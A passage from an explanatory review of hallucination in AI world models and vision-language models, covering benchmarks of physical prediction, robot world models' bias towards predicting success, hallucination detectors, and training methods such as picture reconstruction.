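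In other results, larger models and models trained on more video did only slightly better, or even worse. When the Cosmos models are given three seconds of video instead of one image, going from 16 to 64 billion parameters adds only 1.6 points. V-JEPA 2 trained on far more video than V-JEPA but did worse on the original IntPhys. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) describes a V-JEPA model trained on a few hundred hours of video from young children's head-mounted cameras, less than 0.01% of V-JEPA 2's data. That model scored 50% on IntPhys 2, compared with 52% for V-JEPA 2. But when every model scores near 50%, the test may be too hard to reveal gradual progress.

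The children's footage runs to a few hundred hours, a small part of the 16,000 in LeCun's comparison with a four-year-old, so the result doesn't refute his estimate. But a child also pushes, drops and throws things, and Motamed and colleagues describe the sceptics' argument that a model which only watches will struggle to separate causes from coincidences. *World Models* (2026), a survey, leaves open whether passive video is enough, and says that today's generators capture regularities that correlate with physics without enforcing its laws.

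Kang and colleagues' experiments suggest why both sides have evidence. Scale worked well within the range of the training data and for new combinations of familiar objects, but it didn't help with speeds and sizes beyond that range. If modern generators learn the same way, more footage will keep reducing their errors by making more situations familiar. But speeds, materials, camera angles and arrangements of objects can vary without limit, so some situations will always remain unfamiliar. In those situations, a generator will probably keep producing incorrect videos that look as convincing as its correct ones.

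## Do world models predict the real results of actions?

Action-conditioned world models also train on a robot's movements, so they avoid the objection that video generators learn only from observation. In the survey *World Models for Robotic Manipulation*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) count a model as a world model for robot arms only if it helps predict what would happen if the robot pushed, grasped or placed something. They warn that a model can generate plausible video and still get the contact between gripper and object wrong.

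### Replaying a robot's movements

*WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests claim (a), about sensory predictions, by replaying the movements from 335 real recordings in seven world models and comparing the results with the recordings. The recordings show human hands and two kinds of robot picking fruit, hanging towels, pouring water and pulling drawers. Most last about two minutes and contain many separate attempts. Each model receives only the first camera image and the complete list of movements, and generates the rest of the video from them.

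Many attempts fail, for example because the gripper closes on nothing or a cup tips over. For one robot, the AgiBot G2, the researchers first adapted the models with 30 hours of video in which about 20% of attempts failed or went badly. About 40% of attempts in the test recordings failed, so a model that always showed success would do badly. In one fruit-picking test, the real gripper missed the fruit, but the generated video showed a convincing grasp.

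Each of the four measures runs from 0 to 100:

- *Physical state correctness* compares outcomes. The language model GPT-5.5 looks at the last real frame of each attempt and writes short statements about it, such as "The banana is on the table." It then checks which of them are true of the generated frame.
- *Interaction spatial alignment* measures how far the arm and the objects are from their real positions in the image. A typical error of 30 pixels or less earns full marks for distance, and one of 150 pixels or more earns none.
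- *Key interaction area fidelity* measures whether the arm and the objects look right, ignoring the background.
- *Multi-view action coherence* checks the arm's position from three cameras, for models that generate all three views.

For a recording with $N$ attempts, the first measure is

$$S_{\text{phys}} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{1}{J_n}\sum_{j=1}^{J_n} y_{n,j}$$

where $J_n$ is the number of statements about attempt $n$, and $y_{n,j}$ is 1 if statement $j$ is true of the generated frame and 0 if it isn't. When 119 people compared pairs of generated videos with the real ones, their preferences matched the four measures 88% to 93% of the time.

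The table shows results for the AgiBot G2, with the score for the first 30 seconds followed by the score for the whole recording. The combined score is the average of the first three measures.

| Model | Physical state | Spatial alignment | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 72.5 → 60.3 | 81.4 → 73.5 | 73.9 → 63.3 |
| IRASim | 55.6 → 42.1 | 54.0 → 37.6 | 49.2 → 35.0 |
| Ctrl-World | 51.2 → 38.3 | 57.1 → 29.4 | 49.6 → 30.4 |
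| DreamDojo | 53.3 → 38.0 | 54.0 → 18.1 | 50.6 → 27.1 |
| Cosmos 3 Nano | 53.1 → 33.4 | 67.4 → 25.3 | 54.0 → 26.6 |

A physical score of 60 doesn't mean the model got 60% of attempts right. Some statements describe objects that nobody touched, which are easy to get right. But one mistake can count several times, because a fruit that the model wrongly puts in a basket will probably still be there after the next attempt. A score of 100 may not be achievable, since a real robot repeating the same movements might not get exactly the same result.

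### The arm is easier to predict than the object

GE-Sim 2.0 predicts the positions of the arm and the objects much better than it predicts the outcome. In one drawer test, a model scored 80.8 for spatial alignment around the end of an attempt but predicted that the drawer would be open, when the real robot had closed it.

Spatial alignment is partly a test of following instructions, because the commands largely determine where the arm goes. The model has to infer what happens to the object. Duan and colleagues scored the arm and object separately, and Cosmos 3 got 89.4 for the arm and 45.4 for the object, while IRASim got 78.8 and 29.1. Every model showed this gap on both robots and on human hands. These models therefore seem to have learned from action conditioning to predict the robot's own movements much better than the effects of those movements.

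Predictions get worse over long rollouts. Cosmos 3 generates 16 frames at a time and bases them on only the frame just before, so it soon depends on its own output. GE-Sim 2.0 uses four earlier frames as memory and declines much less. But Ctrl-World uses six and its score still falls from 49.6 to 30.4, so memory alone can't explain the difference. The full-length test is also harder than ordinary use, where a robot could observe the scene again after each attempt and start a new prediction.

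GE-Sim 2.0 receives its commands as a drawing of the gripper's path over the camera image. Duan and colleagues suggest that this may explain its lead, but they note that the models also differ in architecture, memory and earlier training. GE-Sim 2.0 had already trained on the AgiBot G1, which is similar to one of the two robots in the test. On the other robot, YAM, its lead over the next-best model in the first 30 seconds shrinks from 19.9 points to 6.8. Over the full YAM recordings, Cosmos 3 predicts outcomes better than GE-Sim 2.0, with a physical score of 62.9 against 49.4.

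### A bias towards success

Robot training data consist mostly of successful demonstrations, since people record them to teach robots what to do. A model can learn from them that grasps succeed, whatever the gripper does. *MiraBench* (2026), another test of robot world models, calls the result "optimism bias". In one case, the robot fails to lift a milk carton, but the generated video shows it lifting the carton with no visible fault.

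The averages from WorldOracle combine successful and failed attempts, so they don't show how common this is. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured it directly in *World Models Dream of Success*. They took successful demonstrations and changed the movements partway through, for example by opening the gripper too early or tilting the wrist. They then ran the changed movements in a simulator to find out which ones failed. They tested Cosmos Policy, a world model that predicts future images and a value that reflects how well the task will go.

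The model predicted a value above 0.5 for 80% of 484 sequences that failed, even after extra training on the official data. It also barely distinguished failures from successes. Its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher value than a randomly chosen failure, was 0.495, and guessing gives 0.5. The model's forecast hardly depended on the change in the robot's movements.

Xu and colleagues then trained the model on altered sequences together with their real outcomes. Across four training runs, the share of failures with a value above 0.5 fell to between 30% and 43%. In the run that reached 30%, the AUROC rose to 0.743, but the model also misjudged more successes as failures (38%, up from 31%). In a test with a real robot arm moving a cup, a model trained only on successes predicted a success-like image for 27 of 30 failures, compared with 10 of 30 for a model trained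 on the altered sequences.

Less optimism isn't always an improvement. On a set of longer tasks, the retrained model gave low values to successes and failures alike. Only 2.5% of failures got a value above 0.5, but 99% of successes got a value of 0.5 or less.

The kind of failure in the training data also matters. With equal numbers of failures, altered demonstrations produced an average gap of 0.124 between the values for successes and failures, while failures that the robot had made on its own produced a gap of only 0.014. Xu and colleagues plausibly explain that if each starting scene comes with only one sequence of movements, a model can learn to predict the outcome from the scene alone. When the same scene appears with two different sequences and two outcomes, only the movements can explain the difference. This limits Sutton's argument that reality corrects wrong predictions, because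 recordings can only correct a model about actions that someone has tried.

In *Beyond the Happy Path*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested five pretrained world models on simulated grasps, many of them slightly misplaced or mistimed. These models had a different default, and tended to predict that objects would stay near where they started even when the gripper had pushed or turned them. The best model's error in predicting how objects move was only 10.4% lower than the error from simply repeating the first frame, and two models did worse than the repeated frame.

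Further training on a mixture of simulated successes and failures reduced this error by 28.2% for Cosmos 3 Nano, and by 35.0% for objects that weren't in the new training data. The new examples alone reduced the error by about 25%, and the rest of the reduction came from changing the loss to put more weight on the object and the point of contact. But the same training raised DreamDojo's object error by 21%. A shortage of failures also can't be the whole explanation, because before the extra training Cosmos 3 Nano did nearly as badly on clips without a failure (an error of 8.67) as on clips with one (9.44). The simulated scenes were probably unfamiliar to it as well.

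### Where training data are thin

Hansen and Wang argue that world models hallucinate mainly because they lack data about particular situations, which they call a gap in coverage. They tested this with a 350-million-parameter model and 427 hours of simulated video from 210 tasks, including arcade games, walking and robot manipulation. They kept ten tasks out of the initial training. Since every task has a live simulator, they could check any prediction and collect more data where they wanted.

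Their model has an encoder that compresses each frame into a set of numbers $z$, a dynamics model that predicts the next $z$ from the action, and a decoder that turns $z$ back into a picture. They describe a failure for each stage:

- *Perceptual hallucination* happens before any prediction, as with the maze that came back with the wrong walls.
- *Action marginalization* means that the prediction hardly changes with the action. To detect it, they swap actions between clips. If this raises the prediction error by less than 10%, they count the actions as ignored.
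- *Scene divergence* happens as a rollout continues, as with the teleporting ball in Pong. They count a scene as divergent when the generated frames match reality no better than repeating the last real frame would.

They also propose three warning signals that need no labels and no extra training. The first turns the predicted frame $\hat z$ into a picture and encodes it again:

$$u_r = \lVert \hat z - \text{Encode}(\text{Decode}(\hat z)) \rVert$$

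If the picture shows something the encoder hasn't learned to represent, the two versions differ. The second signal measures how much the prediction still changes in the later steps of removing noise. The third measures how much several predictions differ when each starts from different random noise. All three signals are divided by the usual amount of movement in the scene, because busy scenes raise them even when the prediction is good.

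On 9,000 clips that the model hadn't trained on, each signal correlated with rollout quality at about 0.8 in magnitude, with higher signals indicating a worse match with reality. The signals also identified divergent scenes with an AUROC between 0.92 and 0.94, but the amount of movement alone reached 0.93. One reason may be that repeating the last frame is hard to beat when little moves, so the definition of divergence depends on movement. The signals had a clearer advantage in finding ignored actions, scoring 0.87 to 0.89 against 0.80 for movement.

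The best evidence for the coverage explanation concerns perceptual hallucination. The model's encoder and decoder reproduced frames from familiar tasks with a PSNR of 38.3 decibels, but frames from the ten new tasks at only 17.3. PSNR measures how closely two images match, and each extra 10 decibels means a tenth of the squared error. An encoder and decoder from the video generator Wan 2.1, which had trained on far more varied video, reached 36.6 on the new tasks. After Hansen and Wang trained the model's own encoder and decoder on examples of those tasks, they reached 38.0.

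More footage of a task doesn't necessarily mean better coverage of it, because a thousand nearly identical clips may add less than ten different ones. The number of training frames for a task predicted hallucination little better than guessing (0.60 for ignored actions and 0.53 for divergence). Still, twenty tasks had supplied 26% of all frames and the twenty smallest only 0.7%, and sampling every task equally during further training helped. It improved the match between rollouts and reality by 0.88 decibels and made the model more sensitive to actions. Training only the encoder and decoder this way improved the match by 0.42 decibels and hardly changed sensitivity to actions.

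### Fifty new recordings

For the ten new tasks, Hansen and Wang collected 50 trajectories per task in several ways and retrained the model on each set. In the "curiosity" method, the model simulates several possible courses of action, and the system carries out the one with the highest first warning signal. This directs data collection to places where the model is likely to be wrong. The planning score measures, from 0 to 1, how well a planner performs when using the model.

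| New data | Match with reality, compared with repeating the last frame | Planning score |
|---|---|---|
| None | −12.5 dB | 0.276 |
| No movement | +0.7 dB | 0.163 |
| Random movement | +2.7 dB | 0.228 |
| Curiosity | +3.0 dB | 0.325 |
| Expert | +2.8 dB | 0.362 |
| Human play | +3.9 dB | 0.362 |
| All combined | +4.0 dB | 0.390 |

Data collected through curiosity came within about 10% of the expert and human data without needing a skilled player. Every kind of new data made the predicted frames much more accurate, even recordings in which the robot or game character did nothing. But those recordings, and recordings of random actions, led to worse planning than adding no new data.

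Hansen and Wang explain that planning depends on a narrow range of useful situations, which random movement may never reach. The planner also starts its search from actions suggested by a component that imitates recorded behaviour. If that component learned from the new recordings, expert data could raise the score without making the world model more accurate, and random data could lower the score. The scores come from only three attempts per task, so the small differences between them are uncertain.

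The study supports coverage as an important cause of fabrication, but its abstract may overstate the case by calling it "inherently" the cause. The researchers varied the data much more than the design of the dynamics model, so a different design might also help. They say the results may not carry over to models with billions of parameters or to real robots, whose sensors are noisy and capture only part of the scene. The results fit the experiments with simulated balls and the theory of text models, both of which link errors to gaps in the training data.

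### Can a detector catch the errors?

Warning signals seem to be weaker on real robot video. *World Models That Know When They Don't Know* (2025) describes video models that map their confidence in each part of the picture. In one video, the robot picks up a carrot that wasn't there before. Lower confidence went with larger errors, but the correlations were only between −0.13 and −0.37. These figures aren't directly comparable with Hansen and Wang's 0.8, because the two studies measure confidence and error differently.

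Another approach is to train a separate network to detect suspect predictions. In *MEND*, Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026) train a network on pairs of consecutive real states, never on the world model's own predictions. They add noise to the second state, and the network learns to estimate how to remove it. They then give the network a state predicted by the world model, and treat the prediction as suspect if the network would change it a lot to make it a likely successor of the current state.

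The detector had an AUROC of 0.80 in one simulated navigation task and 0.69 in another. The researchers had labelled the half of predictions with the larger errors as hallucinated, so the test measures how well the detector finds worse predictions, not outright inventions. The detector was also fairly good at locating errors within the picture. Using the same network to correct predictions reduced their error by 6.4% in one task and 3.0% in the other.

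The correction is small partly because some wrong predictions are possible states. If the model puts a character in the wrong corridor of a maze, the picture may contain nothing impossible. Alrasheed and colleagues distinguish states that no action could produce from states that a different action would have produced. A missed grasp shown as a success is usually the second kind, since a slightly different movement would have lifted the fruit. Their main detector ignores the action, so it would probably miss this error. Versions that used the action did no better in their tests, and one that tried to infer the action from the two states did no better than chance.

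*HaWMPO* uses a detector that receives both the planned actions and the generated frames. Its developers replayed recorded actions, including some from failed attempts, in the world model and compared the generated frames with the real ones. They trained the detector to estimate the mismatch, so it doesn't need the real frames after training. On 50 clips labelled by people, 18 of them as hallucinated, the detector reached an AUROC of 0.94. Using poor image quality alone to identify hallucinations gave an AUROC of 0.31, well below chance, so the hallucinated clips tended to look better than the accurate ones. These figures are imprecise because they come from only 50 clips, but they are a good reason not to judge a world model by how realistic its videos look.

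The system uses the detector's score $H$ to reduce the reward $R$ that a robot's control program earns in an imagined rollout:

$$\hat R = (1-\alpha H)R$$

With $\alpha = 0.3$, this raised the final success rate by 8.0 points on one group of simulated tasks and 2.6 points on another, but lowered it by 2.4 points on a third. With a stronger penalty, the success rate on the third group rose by 2.2 points instead. The detector seems accurate enough to be of some use in the simulator where it trained, though whether world models improve robot control in general is a separate question.

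Scarce data and biased data probably call for different detectors. Where data are scarce, a model's repeated predictions often disagree, and Hansen and Wang's signals can detect this. If the data are biased towards success, the predictions could agree even when they are wrong. Suppose 95 of every 100 recorded grasps succeeded, and the model's predictions don't reflect that the gripper is now a centimetre too far to the left. The model will predict success in about 95 of 100 runs, and a planner could wrongly treat that agreement as certainty. A detector like the one in *HaWMPO*, which takes the action as an input and has been trained on failed attempts, is more likely to detect the error, provided its training included similar misses.

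## Do models that take in images describe them accurately?

Researchers can compare a world model's frames with a recording, but a vision-language model (VLM) answers in words, so they compare its statements with the picture. This tests claim (b), that training on sensory prediction makes models fabricate less about scenes they are shown. The best VLMs now answer most simple questions about pictures correctly, though they still miscount objects and misjudge positions. In a few experiments, adding a visual objective to a VLM's training seems to have helped a little, probably because the model keeps more detail from the picture.

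### How benchmarks count errors

The benchmark POPE consists of yes-or-no questions of the form "Is there a fork in the image?" It has six questions per picture and 3,000 in total, according to *Not All Tokens and Heads Are Equally Important* (2025). Half are about objects in the picture and half about absent ones. *VIGOR* (2026) lists three ways of choosing the absent objects: random, popular (common across the whole dataset) and adversarial (often found alongside the objects in the picture).

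Suppose a picture shows a street with a bus, a car and a traffic light. A model is asked whether the picture contains each of these objects, and also whether it contains a motorcycle, a bicycle and a truck, which are absent. The model answers yes for the three real objects and the motorcycle, and no for the other two. Its accuracy is 5/6, or 83%. Its precision, the share of its yes answers that are right, is 3/4, or 75%. Its recall, the share of real objects it finds, is 100%. A model that always answers yes also has a recall of 100%, but its accuracy and precision are only 50%.

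*What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives results for LLaVA-1.5, a small open model that much of this research uses. When the absent objects in the questions were chosen at random, 92% of the model's yes answers were right, compared with 81% when they were chosen adversarially. Its recall was about 73% in both cases, so it also missed more than a quarter of the objects that were there.

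POPE only tests whether a model can tell if an object is present in an image. A model could get every question right and still call a red bus blue. POPE also can't detect invented objects that its questions don't mention, and it gives no credit for answering "I can't tell".

CHAIR tests free descriptions instead. The model receives a picture and the request "Please describe this image in detail", and a program compares the objects it mentions with a list of those in the picture. *One Token, Two Fates* (2026) describes its two scores, one for individual objects and one for whole descriptions:

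$$\text{CHAIR}_I = \frac{\text{invented objects mentioned}}{\text{all objects mentioned}} \qquad \text{CHAIR}_S = \frac{\text{descriptions with an invented object}}{\text{all descriptions}}$$

A model can improve its CHAIR score by saying less. If it lists a bus, a car, a traffic light and a motorcycle on the street, a quarter of its objects are invented and the description counts as faulty, but mentioning only the bus earns a perfect score. *Reducing Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Emphasizing Image-negative Tokens* (2026) reports that most methods for reducing hallucination also make models mention fewer real objects. The method with the lowest hallucination rate in its comparison achieved that rate by shortening the descriptions.

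HallusionBench asks yes-or-no questions about charts, maps and optical illusions, often showing both an original figure and an edited version. A model that answers from memory will tend to give the same answer for both. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, LLaVA-1.5 got every question right for 18% of the figures, every question wrong for 20%, and a mix of right and wrong for the other 62%. About three-quarters of its errors were answering yes when the correct answer was no, whereas most of its errors on POPE were the reverse. A drawback of HallusionBench is that looking carefully can lead to the wrong answer, because two lines in an illusion may look different but have the same length.

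The choice of benchmark can reverse the ranking of two models. *Reconstructive Visual Instruction Tuning* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4V scored 75.4 on POPE, while the much smaller LLaVA-1.5 scored 86.2. On HallusionBench, GPT-4V scored 65.8 and LLaVA-1.5 scored 47.5.

Some video benchmarks use multiple choice. In WorldPrediction, a model sees one picture from before an action and one from after it, and has to choose which of four clips explains the change, so guessing would score 25% (Chen, Shukor and colleagues, 2025, *VL-JEPA*). A wrong choice means that the model misunderstood the change, but it doesn't show how often the model would invent something when describing a clip in its own words.

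### When expectations override the image

A language prior is the probability a model assigns to words based on text statistics alone. Many descriptions of streets mention motorcycles, so a model that has begun to describe a street already gives the word "motorcycle" some probability. The picture should correct this if it shows no motorcycle, but sometimes the model mentions one anyway.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Instruction-Visual Binding Weakens*, describe a model that wrongly answered yes when asked whether a picture contained a motorcycle. They examined it with a logit lens, which translates a model's internal activity into words. The lens produced words that matched the picture, including "bus", at the positions holding the picture and the question. At the position where the answer would appear, the model favoured "Yes". The model therefore held information about the bus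 that its answer didn't reflect. *NoLan* (2026) similarly concludes from its own experiments that the vision encoder usually detects the objects well even when the model hallucinates, and that the language model's expectations then sway the answer.

One way to test this explanation is to remove the picture. *PostAlign* (2025) did so and found that invented words tended to appear anyway, which means that the picture wasn't their source. Zhao and colleagues measured the picture's influence on each word $w$ by running the model with and without it:

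$$\Delta(w) = \log P(w \mid \text{picture, text so far}) - \log P(w \mid \text{text so far})$$

Suppose a model is describing a picture of a breakfast table. If "mug" has a probability of 0.60 with the picture and 0.05 without it, $\Delta$ is about 2.5, so the word depends heavily on the picture. If "fork" has probabilities of 0.30 and 0.28, $\Delta$ is 0.07, and the model would be almost as likely to mention a fork without the picture.

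LLaVA-1.5's average $\Delta$ fell from 0.39 in the first half of a description to 0.07 in the second, and Shikra's fell from 1.13 to 0.41. However, a low $\Delta$ identified invented words only slightly better than guessing (an AUROC of 0.588), which is partly to be expected, since a model can predict a word like "the" without the picture.

Invented objects also tend to appear late in long descriptions. LeCun's argument about compounding errors would explain this by length alone. Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, found evidence for another cause. They cropped pictures to the central third, which left the model less to describe. In a separate test, they put two sentences about the picture into the prompt and asked for other details. Both changes made invented objects appear earlier.

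They suggest that the model runs out of things it recognizes but keeps generating text to complete the description. They also gave each picture to the models with five different prompts. About 30% of the invented objects appeared in only one of the five answers, so most were repeated. Independent errors would probably have varied more. The request for detail seems to work like the tests that reward guessing, since it leads the model to continue even when it has nothing left to report.

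A poor view of an image can make a model miss objects rather than invent them. *MINT* (2025) cut the number of image tokens that LLaVA-1.5 received from 576 to 72, and the model's accuracy on POPE's random questions fell from 84.3% to 69.4%. The paper's accuracy and F1 scores (F1 combines precision and recall) imply that the share of real objects the model found fell from about 77% to about 43%, while the share of absent objects it said were present fell from about 8% to about 4%. A better view could therefore raise a POPE score without reducing invention.

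### More thinking, less seeing

Many newer VLMs write out their reasoning before they answer. In *More Thinking, Less Seeing?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared eight such models with the Qwen2.5-VL models they were built from. On five perception benchmarks, all eight did worse than their base models, at both 3 and 7 billion parameters. In one case, a reasoning model counted three people in a picture of four. Models trained only with reinforcement learning lost less accuracy than those first trained on worked examples.

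The reasoning models also gave less attention to the image tokens and more to the question, especially when their reasoning was long. But attention is only weak evidence about the cause, because Hu and colleagues found similar attention patterns for accurate and invented words. Accuracy on perception tests generally rose and then fell as the reasoning got longer, and leaving the reasoning empty also lowered it.

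The way developers reward reasoning may be part of the problem. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen2.5-VL on geometry problems by reinforcement learning, but replaced the diagrams with blank or unrelated images in some runs. They then tested the models on four benchmarks of visual mathematics with the correct images:

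| Training | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 50.9% |
| Correct images | 44.7% | 53.5% |
| Blank images | 42.3% | 53.2% |
| Unrelated images | 42.5% | 54.2% |

For the smaller model, training on blank images produced about half the gain of training on the correct ones. For the larger model, whether the images were blank or correct made almost no difference. The reward depends only on the final answer, so a model that reaches it by reasoning from the text gets the same reward as one that uses the diagram. The tests measure mathematical ability rather than image description, but they show that a model can improve on a visual benchmark without getting better at perceiving images.

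### What current models still get wrong

The models in the 2025 comparison were small, and far stronger ones have since replaced them. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on 544 questions that are easy for people, a little over half of which come with a picture. One picture question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front have no steam rising from them.

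The questions are in groups of four similar ones, and each model tried every question six times. Kelly and colleagues wanted to know how often a model would get a whole group right every time. If the model is right on $c_j$ of its six attempts at question $j$, the score for the group is

$$\prod_{j=1}^{4} \binom{c_j}{4} \Big/ \binom{6}{4}$$

This is the probability that four randomly chosen attempts at each question are all correct. A model that makes one mistake in its 24 attempts has an ordinary accuracy of 96% but scores only 5/15, or 33%, for the group.

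The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, and averaged 86% on the strict measure. Both GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 did worse on the groups that test vision than on mathematical and symbolic questions. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 90% on vision and 98% on the mathematical and symbolic questions, while Claude Fable 5.2 scored 62% and 83%.

More reasoning no longer seems to make models worse at vision, but it doesn't help much. When Kelly and colleagues raised Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high, its strict score on mathematical and symbolic questions rose from 55.1% to 97.5%, while its vision score rose only from 66.8% to 69.9%. They compared one model at two settings, whereas Liu, Xu and colleagues compared a reasoning model with its base. Training to reason could therefore still have reduced the model's visual accuracy somewhat at both settings.

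Visual perception errors made up 73% of all wrong answers. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of wrong answers) and miscounting (23%). Only 8% came from answering a familiar version of the question instead of the one asked, such as giving the textbook solution to a riddle with a changed detail. A language model assigned these causes, and a second one agreed in 84% of cases.

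These errors seem different from the motorcycles that the small models invented. About 40% of the failures were near misses, such as counting seven mugs when there are eight. That is an input-faithfulness error, but the model has mostly seen what is there. If most of the remaining errors come from poor vision, that would support claim (b), because better visual training could reduce them. However, we can't tell from the labels whether they do. A model might also miscount the mugs because it expects a certain number, and that error would look like poor vision.

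The models also declined to give a definite answer in only 4% of their wrong attempts. But Anthropic's models expressed some doubt in 39% of their failures, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's.

Models did much worse on another benchmark, *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which has 2,876 visual questions that three people had each answered correctly. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, solved 65.6% of them within three tries, and no model solved more than 27.5% of the counting questions. Yet GPT-6 Astra was right 96.8% of the time on a single try in *Humanity's First Exam*. The two tests cover different material, and both teams chose questions partly because models found them hard, so neither figure estimates how often a model will misdescribe an ordinary photo. People also made mistakes on *Humanity's First Exam*, where a single person was right 90.8% of the time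 on the sample of questions that people answered.

### Training a model to rebuild the picture

None of these results isolates the effect of a sensory training objective. Wang and colleagues tested a visual objective by training the same models with and without a method called Ross.

Ordinary training doesn't penalize a VLM for losing track of a chip in a mug's handle that the caption leaves out. Ross does. It takes the language model's outputs at the positions that hold the picture, which developers normally ignore, and uses them to rebuild the picture. It compresses the picture, adds noise, and trains a small extra network to remove the noise with the help of those outputs. The total loss is

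$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + \mathbb{E}\,\lVert J(z_t;\, x_{\text{image}},\, t) - \epsilon \rVert^2$$

where $z_t$ is the noisy picture, $t$ the noise level, $\epsilon$ the added noise, $x_{\text{image}}$ the language model's outputs at the picture's positions, and $J$ the extra network. If those outputs no longer contain the chip, $J$ will have trouble restoring it. The method adds about 10% to training time, and the model doesn't need the extra network to answer questions afterwards.

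Wang and colleagues trained four combinations of vision encoder and language model, each with and without the added loss. The table gives the score without the loss, then with it. MMVP, in the last column, tests visual patterns that common encoders tend to miss, such as which way an animal is facing.

| Encoder and language model | POPE | HallusionBench | MMVP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, Vicuna-7B | 86.3 → 87.2 | 52.5 → 55.8 | 28.0 → 36.0 |
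| CLIP, Qwen2-7B | 87.9 → 88.4 | 55.0 → 56.7 | 29.3 → 42.0 |
| SigLIP, Vicuna-7B | 86.0 → 86.8 | 50.4 → 53.2 | 27.3 → 38.0 |
| SigLIP, Qwen2-7B | 88.5 → 88.7 | 57.3 → 58.2 | 40.7 → 49.3 |

All twelve scores went up. The average gain was 0.6 points on POPE, 2.2 on HallusionBench and 10.0 on MMVP. The gains on POPE and HallusionBench each amount to about 5% fewer errors. Chance could account for some of the POPE gains, since a score of 87% on 3,000 questions has a standard error of about 0.6 points. The models could also have found more real objects rather than invented fewer, but the table doesn't list precision and recall separately.

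This is still the most direct evidence here for claim (b), because the data and the rest of the model stayed the same. But Ross rebuilds a picture the model has already received rather than predicting what a camera will register next, so it doesn't test sensory prediction in LeCun and Sutton's sense. VIVAS and Youtu-VL, the 2026 models that learn to predict visual tokens as well as text, extend the idea of giving the visual side its own training target.

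Wang and colleagues also trained a model to create pictures from captions. The comparison uses the same 102,000 captioned pictures for each objective:

| Added objective | POPE | HallusionBench | MMVP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2 | 55.1 | 32.0 |
| Rebuild the picture in the input | 87.6 | 56.3 | 37.3 |
| Create a picture from its caption | 85.4 | 52.0 | 30.0 |

Training the model to rebuild pictures improved all three scores, while training it to create them from captions lowered all three. This is probably because a caption such as "a mug on a table" leaves out the mug's colour, so a model that creates the picture has to make one up. A model that rebuilds a picture only has to keep the colour it was given. The comparison is flawed, though, because Wang and colleagues converted captioning examples into drawing examples to teach the model to create pictures, so this version also had less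 practice at describing what it saw.

The researchers also tried different targets for the rebuilding task. Rebuilding raw pixels worked less well than rebuilding compressed features, which fits LeCun's experience with pixel prediction. The best compressed features came from an encoder designed to reproduce pictures accurately, which probably keeps the most detail. Leaving out detail seems to be a disadvantage when a model describes a picture it has been given, although LeCun counts it as a strength of latent prediction.

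### A model with a predictive video encoder

VL-JEPA, whose developers include LeCun, comes closer to sensory prediction. Its video encoder, V-JEPA 2, learned from video without captions by predicting latent representations. Chen and colleagues froze this encoder and trained the rest of the model on captioned pictures and videos, then on questions and answers.

The rest of the model also predicts features, but of text. Given a video and a question, it predicts a vector that represents the answer. For the question "What will happen here if I flip this light switch down?", "the lamp goes off" and "the room goes dark" might both be correct. These answers share few words, but their vectors should be close together, so the model doesn't have to learn each wording separately. For a yes-or-no question, it picks the answer whose vector is closest to its prediction.

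VL-JEPA, which has 1.6 billion parameters, was better than much larger models at identifying which action had changed a scene. It chose the right clip in 65.7% of WorldPrediction's questions, compared with 57.0% for Qwen2.5-VL-72B. But it was no better than ordinary small VLMs at saying what was in a picture. It scored 85.7% on POPE, about the same as LLaVA-1.5-7B (85.9%), and 86.3% on POPEv2, a newer version of the test, where Qwen2-VL-2B scored 91.3%.

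These comparisons can't show whether predictive training improves accuracy, because the models also differ in their training data, language models, image resolution and way of answering. Chen and colleagues also took most of the other models' scores from earlier publications. Any of these differences could hide a benefit from the encoder or make one appear where there is none. Even within the Qwen2-VL family, POPEv2 scores fall as the models get larger, from 91.3% with 2 billion parameters to 87.0% with 7 billion and 79.4% with 72 billion. The largest model is unlikely to be the worst at recognizing what is in an image, so the scores must also reflect something else, perhaps each model's tendency to answer yes. VL-JEPA's lead on WorldPrediction is also hard to interpret, because the model was trained on descriptions of actions in instructional videos, which may suit that test.

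In one controlled comparison, Chen and colleagues trained two models on the same data with the same encoder, one to predict answer vectors and the other to predict tokens. After 15 million examples, the model that predicted vectors had the correct label among its top five guesses for 41.0% of videos, compared with 27.2% for the model that predicted tokens. But neither model used V-JEPA 2 as its encoder, and the comparison included no hallucination test. The result supports learning from text by predicting vectors instead of tokens, but it doesn't show whether an encoder that learned by predicting video makes a model's descriptions more accurate.

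### Prediction or detail?

The results so far suggest that learning to capture visual detail helps more than learning to predict. Ross doesn't train the model to forecast anything, yet it improved every score, with by far the largest gains on fine visual patterns. VL-JEPA uses an encoder that learned by prediction, and its POPE score is ordinary. Ross is stronger evidence because its comparison changed only the training objective.

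The two methods also act on different parts of the model. V-JEPA 2's training shaped the encoder, before any language model was involved. Ross trains the language model itself to keep the picture's content as it processes it. That could matter a great deal if Hu and colleagues are right that the correct information often reaches the model without affecting its answer, because a better encoder would then supply more information that the model doesn't use. Ross does seem to increase attention to the picture, which on MMVP was about 16% higher on average than in an ordinary LLaVA model.

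Forecasting lies somewhere between rebuilding a picture and creating one. Most of the next frame of a video is already visible in the current one, so a model that predicts it has to keep the detail. The model has to guess the parts that aren't visible, like the ball in the closed box. Forecasting might therefore give some of the benefit of rebuilding and some of the harm of creating, and the balance could depend on how far ahead the model predicts.

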